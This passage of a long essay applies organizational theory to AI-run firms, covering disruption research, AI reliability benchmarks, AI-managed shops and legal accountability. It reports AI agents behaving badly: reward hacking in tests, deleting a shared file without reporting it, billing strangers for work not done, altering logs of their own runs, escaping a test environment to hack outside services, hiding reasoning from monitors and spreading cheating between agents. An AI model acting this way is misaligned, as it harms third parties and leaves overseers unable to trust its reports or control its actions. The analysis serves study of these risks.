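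The case studies are detailed, but Henderson and Clark did their interviews after the winners were known. They also acknowledge that other problems contributed to the failures, such as rapid changes of top management at Kasper. The run of four new leaders is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each incumbent had an even chance of keeping its position, all four would lose it about 6% of the time.

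### Disk drives and disruption

Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, describes firms that, unlike Kasper, understood a new product well enough but saw no reason to make it. In the late 1970s, disk-drive makers sold 14-inch drives to makers of mainframe computers, who wanted more storage. New firms offered 8-inch drives, which stored much less but fitted into the smaller minicomputers. Two-thirds of the established firms never introduced an 8-inch drive, and the rest were about two years late. The small drives then improved until mainframe makers wanted them too.

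Of the 17 firms that made disk drives in 1976, all but IBM had failed or been bought by 1995. But 109 of the 129 firms that entered the industry during those years also failed, or 84%, compared with the 94% of established firms that failed or were bought. With only 17 established firms, the gap could easily be due to chance. The newcomers also had less time to fail.

Christensen and Michael Raynor later developed the disk-drive account into a general theory of disruptive innovation. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested it in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, a 2015 article in MIT Sloan Management Review. They took 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had presented as examples, and asked at least one expert on each whether it had the four main elements of the theory:

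- Established firms were steadily improving their products (53 cases).
- The improvements went beyond what customers needed (17 cases).
- The established firms could have responded but did not (47 cases).
- They floundered as a result (48 cases).

Only seven cases had all four elements. If the elements were unrelated, four or five cases would have all of them by chance, so they seem to occur together only slightly more often than chance would produce. The second element was present in the fewest cases. For example, film studios replaced hand animation because it cost too much, rather than because it was better than audiences needed. In other cases, established firms had little freedom to respond. American law schools could not move their teaching online because their accreditation limited the hours they could teach that way.

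Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that this test takes a very literal view of the theory. A firm can ignore a cheap rival and lose to it even if its own products never exceeded customers' needs. But Christensen used that excess to explain why customers accept a cheaper and simpler product. Without it, the theory is mainly a warning not to overlook small competitors, and managers cannot use it to identify the dangerous ones. Christensen himself sometimes picked the wrong ones. He and Joseph Bower warned that makers of 2.5-inch drives were repeating the old mistake by ignoring 1.8-inch drives, but larger drives came to dominate the industry, and by 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch ones.

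The 48 cases in which established firms floundered don't give a general failure rate, because Christensen and Raynor chose them to illustrate failure. King and Baatartogtokh also suggest explanations other than managers' mistakes. In at least 40% of the cases, large-scale production had become more profitable, so the industry had room for fewer firms. In at least 30%, newcomers outnumbered established firms. If five established firms and 95 newcomers each have the same chance of finding the best business model, a newcomer will find it 95% of the time, even if the established firms are perfectly flexible.

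### Unable or unwilling?

An established firm may also delay because it has less to gain. Suppose its old product earns 10 a year, and selling a new product as well would raise its earnings to 14. If developing the new product costs the equivalent of 5 a year, the firm would be left with 9, so it is better off waiting. A newcomer that would earn 6 from the new product would gain 1 after the same cost, because it has no old sales to lose. Economists call the loss of old sales to a firm's own new product cannibalization.

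The threat of entry can reverse the established firm's decision. If a newcomer would cut the old product's earnings to 7, and the established firm could keep the newcomer out by moving first, the firm should move first and accept 9.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, estimated the strength of these motives among disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to innovate before their rivals and much lower costs than newcomers, but they were still slower to do so. Cannibalization can explain at least 57% of the gap.

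On this estimate, much of the delay was a business decision rather than an inability to change. But the estimate comes from a model in which firms weigh future profits, and such a model can't easily distinguish a firm that chose to wait from one that, like Kasper, misunderstood the new technology. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, warned that testing economic incentives alone gives misleading results if organizational problems matter too. Such problems did matter in photolithography, where established firms' research on radical innovations was less productive than newcomers'. The effect of inertia could therefore be larger or smaller than the remaining 43% of Igami's gap.

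A firm's best response depends on whether it is held back by inertia or by the wish to protect its old product. O'Reilly and Tushman, in *Ambidexterity as a Dynamic Capability* (2008), discuss firms that develop a new business while still running the old one, often in separate units. A separate unit can build its own routines, which addresses inertia. It also has no old product to protect, but this helps only if headquarters lets it take customers from the rest of the company.

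### What newcomers still need

Typesetting machines first cast letters in metal, then exposed them on photographic film, and finally generated them digitally. Each shift made important skills obsolete, yet established makers often survived. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) studied the industry from 1886 to 1990 and found that specialized complementary assets had protected these firms.

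Complementary assets are things other than the technology itself, such as factories, sales staff and a reputation, that a firm needs to sell a product. They are generic if anyone can buy them, and specialized if they suit a particular product and take years to build. The typesetting firms had sales and service networks and their own libraries of fonts. A newspaper that had used one maker's typeface for decades could not get it from a newcomer with a better machine.

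Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, tested the idea in four industries over 26 years. They considered all four new technologies competence-destroying, but only two left established firms with specialized assets that newcomers needed. The last column of the table shows the average number of alliances that companies in each industry formed per year after the new technology arrived.

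| Industry | New technology | Established firms' useful assets | Alliances per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Personal computer | Few, since shops and resellers could sell the machines | 5 |
| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Few, since independent resellers already existed | 6 |
| Pharmaceuticals | Biotechnology | Regulatory expertise and large sales forces | 78 |
| Telecommunications | Wireless telephony | Switching networks | 53 |

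Rothaermel and Hill predicted that established firms as a group would do worse in computers and steel, and better in pharmaceuticals and telecommunications, and the results broadly matched. In pharmaceuticals, a scientist who moved from traditional drug screening to genetic engineering lost an estimated 80% or more of the relevant skills. But a biotechnology firm still had to take its drug through clinical trials and sell it to doctors. Genentech, for example, developed a genetically engineered insulin, and the established firm Eli Lilly managed the trials and distributed the product.

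Four industries are too few to rule out other explanations. American steelmakers, for example, had also taken on expensive pension and health-care commitments while trade barriers protected them from foreign competitors. King and Baatartogtokh blame these costs for much of the damage. Steelmakers might therefore have declined even if their sales networks had kept their value.

Complementary assets can also hurt established firms. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) argues that a firm's existing assets influence which new technology it invests in. For instance, a firm with a large repair network might prefer a design that needs repairs. A new technology may also replace the complementary assets. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) conclude that established firms then do best to cooperate with one another against the newcomers.

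A new technology most endangers an established firm when it changes both the work and the way the product reaches customers. The danger is also serious when familiar parts of the product start to depend on one another in ways the firm's departments don't notice. A firm is much safer if newcomers need something only established firms have, or if it can use skills close to its old ones, as Haveman's savings and loan associations did. Structural inertia slows a firm's response in all these situations, but how much a slow response harms the firm depends on its other assets.

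### Newcomers, converts and the Red Queen

Drug companies took up biotechnology through alliances and stayed important, but in the photolithographic aligner industry, new firms kept replacing the old leaders as technology changed. Inertia theory emphasizes replacement, while Red Queen theory, another branch of organizational ecology, emphasizes adaptation.

William Barnett and Morten Hansen introduced Red Queen theory to the study of organizations in 1996. They named it after a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If a bank loses customers to a rival and improves its service to win them back, the rival then has to improve too. After several rounds, neither may have gained on the other, but both serve customers better than a bank that never had a competitor. Organizations with a long history of competition should therefore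 be strong, whereas inertia theory predicts that organizations adapt slowly and fall behind when the environment changes.

Péli (2009), in *Fit by Founding, Fit by Adaptation*, used formal logic to show that the two theories can be compatible. They appeared to contradict each other because the terms "environmental change" and "adaptation" were used broadly in both. With more precise definitions, Péli derived modified versions of both theories' conclusions that do not conflict.

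Disk drives show why the definitions matter. A firm that increases the capacity of its 14-inch drives every year is adapting to its rivals. Starting to sell small drives to a new kind of customer is also adaptation, but it requires different skills. Red Queen competition gives a firm plenty of practice at the yearly improvements. It may even make the move to small drives harder, because the firm keeps refining skills that may soon matter less.

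Researchers could test this by comparing firms that had faced a lot of competition with firms that had faced little, before and after a technological shift. The firms with more competitive experience should fail less often than the others before the shift. If they fail more often than the others afterward, their experience has become a handicap.

### What happened to firms that adopted AI

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers' use of AI with Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of firms, covering 2017 and 2021. Adopting AI was associated with a short-run fall in productivity of about 1.3 percentage points, after controlling for factors such as size and age. When the researchers also corrected for differences between firms that chose to adopt AI and those that did not, the estimated loss rose to about 60 percentage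 points. Because the estimate changes so much with the method, it is better evidence that adoption was disruptive than of how large the loss was.

Older businesses lost the most. About a third of the loss at older plants came from abandoning structured management practices, the routines managers use to set targets and track production. This fits inertia theory well, because part of the harm came from losing long-established routines. Adopters also had more unfinished goods waiting between stages of production, which might mean that one stage had changed faster than the stages around it.

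Firms that adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, but this comparison includes only firms that survived. Suppose 100 equally large firms adopt AI, 20 close, and the other 80 increase their output by 15%. Among 100 similar firms that don't adopt it, 5 close and the other 95 increase their output by 5%. The surviving adopters grew three times as fast, but together they produce only 92% of what the original 100 did, while the non-adopters' total output is almost unchanged. To find out whether AI helped firms survive, researchers would also need to compare the share of each group that closed.

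Other evidence suggests that AI has so far favored large established firms. Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, found that American firms that invested more in AI workers during the 2010s grew faster in sales and employment. Larger firms gained most, and industries that invested more became more concentrated. Large firms may have had more data and money to use with AI, which would make data and money complementary assets. But firms may also have hired more AI specialists because they expected to grow.

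These two studies cover years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they largely concern systems that made predictions or inspected products. They record whether a firm used AI or employed AI specialists, but not whether a person approved the system's decisions. A factory that uses AI to spot faulty parts, for example, may leave every important decision to its managers. The losses McElheran and colleagues found show that adopting AI can disrupt a firm even when people remain in charge. Handing more decisions to AI would probably change more routines, but these figures can't show how much larger the losses would be.

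Henderson and Clark thought their idea might also apply to links between departments such as manufacturing, marketing and finance. If so, a firm that automates one department may overlook the damage to its links with others. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with an AI system that handles each claim faster and more accurately. The staff also used to warn the people who set prices about new kinds of fraud, although this was in nobody's job description. The insurer may not notice that these warnings have stopped until its prices are too low.

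Newcomers built around AI have no such links to break, but they may still need assets that established firms own. If hospitals and regulators require a licensed doctor to take responsibility for each diagnosis, a start-up with an excellent diagnostic system has to work with an organization that employs doctors, much as Genentech worked with Eli Lilly. Employing doctors would then protect an established clinic even if they were no better than the system at diagnosis. The clinic would lose much of that protection if patients and regulators began to accept diagnoses that no doctor had checked.

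## Are AI-run operations reliable and reproducible enough?

Patients and hospitals will more readily accept AI diagnoses that no doctor has checked if the AI systems are consistently right. Hannan and Freeman's 1984 theory requires consistency in both what an organization delivers and how it is structured. An AI-run operation could have one kind of consistency without the other.

### Why average scores don't measure reliability

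Developers usually report an AI model's average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Suppose two systems each handle 90% of customer requests correctly. The first always succeeds with nine kinds of request out of ten and always fails with the tenth. The second has a 90% chance of success with every request. A firm can send the tenth kind of request to a person and rely on the first system for the rest. It can't do the same with the second system, because any answer might be wrong.

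Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure that separates the two. If a system succeeds on a share p of its repeated attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over all requests, the first system scores 1 and the second 0.64. This is close to Hannan and Freeman's idea of reliability as low variance. It also shows why low variance is not enough, since a system that fails every time gets a perfect score.

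Small error rates add up in long jobs. If a job has 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and any error ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 90% of such jobs, the system would have to get about 99.9% of the steps right.

Most organizations avoid this problem by checking work and redoing what is wrong. Let e be the chance of an error in one step, and c the share of errors that a check catches. If the system redoes a step whenever the check finds an error, and the check never rejects correct work, the chance that an error remains is

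e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this is about 0.001, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the check catches only half the errors, the chance is 60%. A second copy of the same model might well miss many of the errors because it is likely to have the same weaknesses. The formula also assumes that another attempt can succeed, which is wrong if the model makes the same mistake every time.

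*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system that divides writing and checking among AI agents. One agent drafts a document, a second compares it with the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The second agent classed 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69% of 474 small projects, and quality scores rose by an average of 79% from first draft to accepted draft. However, the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work. The system also wrote the paper about itself, and Waites had to correct its errors and settle disputes between the agents.

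### What current tests show

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers.

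The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The table shows four of the 18 models. The last column is the score a model would get on the stricter measure if all its answers had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
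| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did much better than the figures in the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it got wrong only sometimes, which are the only ones where asking again can help.

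A firm could give the questions in the first half to people if it knew which ones they were. But when one of the better models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one, so its past errors are a poor guide to which similar tasks it will get wrong.

These scores probably understate how reliable the models are in everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, which matter less to a firm that works mostly with text.

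Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks, such as changing airline bookings for customers or finding information on the web. They ran each of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. They measured consistency, robustness (whether an agent still succeeds after a technical fault or a change in wording), and predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results).

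Researchers found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months, although the models had become much more accurate. The agents handled technical faults well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. The agents' confidence predicted their results better than before. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

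Newer models may have improved faster. On the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra scored 83% and the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92%. But the exam uses single questions, so it doesn't show whether the newer model is also more consistent over long tasks.

The worst failures matter more to a firm's survival than the typical ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. The earlier comparison of a steady producer with a better but more erratic one assumed normally distributed output, which makes extreme results very rare. If an agent's losses aren't normally distributed, a firm could go years with only small, steady errors and still be at risk of one that ruins it.

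### Agents that cheat

Checks work less well if an agent finds a way to pass them without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated in this way, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

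Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between the best and worst models is so wide that two firms with the same AI-run structure could differ greatly in reliability just because they chose different models.

Even the lowest rate could be a problem for a busy firm. An agent with a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 everyday tasks, if those tasks were independent and offered as many chances to cheat as these scenarios.

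### Are people more reliable?

An AI-run firm can make some mistakes and still survive if it is reliable enough compared with its rivals. Kelly and colleagues asked four people to answer one question from each group without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try. The comparison favors people, because the researchers had dropped questions that two or more of the four people failed and kept only questions that a model had failed. So the best current models make fewer mistakes than a typical unaided person on these tasks.

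This doesn't show that a firm run by AI is more reliable than one run by people. Nobody asked the same person each question several times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. People at work also specialize, use tools and check one another.

People and the models also made different kinds of errors. In the larger set of questions that Kelly and colleagues chose from, people did best on the image questions, where the models were weakest, and worse on logic and arithmetic, where the models were strongest. A person and a model checking each other's work may therefore catch more errors than two people or two copies of a model.

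### What happened when AI ran a business

Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI can run businesses, began in late 2024 with a simulated vending machine. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, reports that early models could barely carry out a sequence of actions. One acted as if its bank account had been hacked and tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human result in the simulation.

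In 2025 Andon Labs also set up a real vending machine at the offices of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The first AI manager gave goods away, turned down profitable deals and described itself as having a body. Later models did better, and by the end of the year the best could run a vending machine at a profit.

That success depended on the customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how reporters in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom manipulated another AI-run machine into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt. Human shopkeepers face dishonest customers too, but few would give away all their stock.

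In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each with its own AI manager. These are harder to run because they have to cover rent and wages. The shop had taken in only $2,000 when *When an AI agent opens a new store* reported on it. One of Andon Labs' founders said the manager could do each task, such as buying stock or setting prices, but perhaps lacked a strategic element. The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the AI model's fees matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

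Trials without human help have gone worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They made no money. One model billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another sent unwanted emails to job seekers. Almost all of them were idle most of the time.

Andon Labs published its latest trial in December 2026. Three leading models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business, but sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 took $698 in sales and lost $203 per business, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026). Losses for individual businesses varied widely, from $18 for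 one that sold nothing to $503 for one that printed funeral programs, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

These trials are weak evidence about whether AI-run businesses would survive. Most new businesses would lose money in their first 77 hours, whoever ran them, and nobody ran a similar shop or café with a human manager for comparison. The shop and café have also stayed open as experiments, whereas an ordinary business with so few customers would probably have closed. Performance on a given task is improving, since vending machines went from losses to profits within a year. But researchers then moved on to harder businesses, where the models are still losing money.

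Profit is also a different test from reliability. A year in the simulated vending business shows both, because Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model's average final balance over five runs and how much it varied:

| Model | Average balance | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |

GPT-6 Astra made the most money, and its results varied the least. The newer Claude model earned slightly more than the older one, but its results varied almost twice as much. If selection favors reliability, a firm might do better to keep the older model, although five runs are too few to be confident of the difference.

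### Can an AI-run firm stay the same?

AI makes an organization's structure easier to reproduce. A firm can run many exact copies of a model and give each one the same written routines, so a new branch can start work with the same rules as the old ones. Silicon Valley firms that changed their employment model tended to lose experienced staff, but AI systems don't resign over a new policy.

Written rules help only if the system applies them. The AI manager of the San Francisco shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the AI had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and someone had to remind it. Pandey (2026) adds in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Nelson and Winter compared routines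 to a fading memory, and the comparison is almost literal for an AI-run firm.

The same model can also respond differently to the same input. Where a model allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues used a setting that should make it pick the most likely next word every time, but the results still varied. One cause is that computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total, and the order may depend on how busy the server is. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different sequence. For example, an agent that handles refunds might check a customer's identity before looking up the purchase one day and do the reverse the next. The firm's roles and lines of authority would stay the same, but its routine would change slightly.

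A more serious threat is that most firms rent their models and don't control when those models change. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose questions in the summer of 2026. By the time they ran the final tests, Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers had to leave 3.5 Flash out. A firm that depended on the old model would, without choosing to reorganize, have had a new one making its decisions.

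The new model is often better on average, but it can fail at tasks the old one handled. Suppose the old model fails on 50 of a firm's 1,000 kinds of task and the new one fails on 30, with 10 in common. The firm has fewer failures overall, but 20 kinds of task that used to work no longer do. Staff may have learned to double-check the original 50 and so may not check these 20.

A firm can avoid unwanted updates by downloading an open-weight model and keeping it. But the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, far more than the best rented ones. On those figures, a firm that wanted to keep its model unchanged would have had to accept less reliable work.

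### Is a model update a core change?

On a literal reading of the 1984 list, replacing the model is a core change if the model does the firm's main work, because an update replaces the skills behind that work all at once. A human organization would have to replace its entire staff overnight to do the same.

Fewer model updates count as core changes under the later criteria. If core changes are those that trigger many others, an update is peripheral as long as the new model works with the same instructions, tools and permissions, but core if the firm has to rewrite its instructions, retrain its checkers and revise its contracts. If core changes are those that violate what an audience takes for granted, most updates are also peripheral, because customers rarely know which model a firm uses. An online companion service might be an exception, since its customers may be attached to the way a particular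 model talks.

Model updates can also shift authority from a firm to its supplier. A bank's credit committee may keep the right to approve every change to its lending rules, but if the supplier can replace the model that applies them, the committee no longer controls how the bank lends. To keep that control, the bank would need a contract that fixes the model version and gives the bank time to test a new one.

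An AI-run firm can change more safely than a human-run one in that it can test the replacement first. It can run the new model on last year's cases, compare the answers with the old model's, and keep the old model until it is satisfied. No firm can test a replacement workforce this way before hiring it. However, the test covers only situations that have already come up, and the firm can't run it once the supplier has withdrawn the old model.

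Nobody seems to have measured whether firms fail more often after a model update. Researchers could start by comparing error rates in the weeks before and after each update. If errors jump and then decline, updates have the effect that Hannan and Freeman expected from reorganization, a higher risk of failure that falls with time. Frequent updates would then be dangerous, because a firm might face a new one before it had recovered from the last.

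### Firms that fail together

Measuring reliability one firm at a time can miss a risk that appears only when many firms use the same model. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% chance per year of failing because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, an average of one firm fails each year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If all the firms use one model and its errors affect every firm at once, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 fail. Each firm's risk is still 1%, and the average is still one failure a year.

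Using models from different suppliers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Kelly and colleagues found that different companies' models often fail on the same questions. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but rarely failed on the other three. The overlap may come from similar training data or methods.

Failures can also spread between agents that see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading, and most agents copied one even when it was labeled as rejected. The formula for checking and redoing work therefore overstates the reliability of teams of agents, because one agent's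 error can raise the error rate of the rest. Vaid studied agents that shared a record of their work, so the danger between firms is greatest where their agents exchange code or documents.

Human organizations have shared weaknesses too, for example from using the same accounting rules or software. But two laboratories with different staff will seldom misread the same blood sample in the same way. If both use the same AI model to read samples, a hospital that splits its work between them gains much less safety than it expects. Years of good results from each laboratory would not reveal the problem, so the hospital would have to ask which model they use.

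## Can AI-run operations account for their actions?

A hospital may find out which AI model its laboratory uses without learning why the model misread a blood sample or who will answer for the mistake. Courts, insurers and regulators want a record of what an organization did and a consistent explanation of why. Hannan and Freeman's idea of accountability covers both, but these institutions usually also want a person or company to answer for what the organization did.

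### Keeping a record

When an AI agent refunds a customer, it can save the customer's message, its own instructions, the model version, every file it opened and the amount it paid, which is more than most employees write down.

The log is useful only if nobody can quietly change it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI monitoring, notes that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs. A firm can guard against this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. If eᵢ is the i-th entry in the log, its code is

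hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Each code depends on the one before, so changing an old entry changes every later code. If the firm sends the newest code to an outsider every day, the outsider can detect any change to earlier entries. But the codes can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

False computer records can do great harm when people trust them. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices after a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise.

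Someone also has to read the records. On August 1, 2012, before the stock market opened, an automated system at the trading firm Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. Nobody acted on them, and after the market opened, faulty software lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Reading a sample of the records often won't help. If 20 of an agent's 100,000 actions in a month are improper, an auditor who reads 500 at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them.

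### Explaining a decision

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An AI-run firm could keep this text on file to explain its actions, but the text does not always show what led to the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes the text as useful for spotting an intention to misbehave. It also warns that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that monitoring the text may stop working as developers change how they build models.

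In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how truthful models' written reasoning is. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

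In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions by asking whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The same Claude model rarely contradicted itself but usually left out the hint that had changed its answer. Hannan and Freeman thought an account had to be consistent but not necessarily true, so such a model could meet their standard while giving the wrong reason.

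Newer models can do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch an AI system that misbehaves. A monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to explain how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from the institute's own tests that several properties monitors depend on were weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected.

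According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its reasoning, up from a previous best of about six minutes. A model that can do this could perhaps also judge a simple loan application before writing anything, so the reasons recorded in the file may have played no part in the decision. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though this doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary work. AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

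OpenAI's researchers expect the problem to grow. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models better at predicting text can also do more without written reasoning, and that some common training methods give models more control over what they write. The measures are imperfect, but the results suggest that firms shouldn't rely on written reasoning to explain what their AI systems do in the long term.

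People also give wrong reasons for their choices. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they said they chose for quality, and none mentioned position.

A firm can test what affects an AI system's decisions without asking the system for its reasons, which gives AI an advantage over human staff. A lender can run a refused application 1,000 times as written and 1,000 times with only the applicant's age changed. If the system approves 50% of the first set and 62% of the second, age affects its decisions, regardless of the explanations it gives. No human loan officer could judge the same file afresh so many times. But the test requires the original model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

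In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A reason written afterwards, even if plausible and consistent, would fail this standard if it did not match the procedure used.

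### Who answers in court

An AI system can't be held legally accountable for a decision. As LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. It is therefore unclear how an AI system could break the law.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

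American law is moving the same way. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue a company whose software screened applications for employers. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated, but warned that treating software and human decision-makers differently could gut the laws against discrimination. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

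California is testing in court how far a company must answer for AI agents that act against its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general sued on November 16 (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The attorney general also called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same challenge and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided the case.

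A company can answer only for actions that someone discovers. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability. In one of their examples, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026, and independent researchers discovered the attack only months later.

Corporate liability also doesn't guarantee accountable human control. Air Canada could pay C$812 without anyone at the airline understanding its chatbot. A large judgment gives managers more reason to learn how their systems work, but it may bankrupt a small firm and leave the victim unpaid.

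### Insurers

Insurance can protect both the firm and the victim if the policy covers AI. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI from parts of a business's liability cover. The broadest applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Jergler mentions no exception for work that a person has approved, so keeping a human reviewer might not restore the cover.

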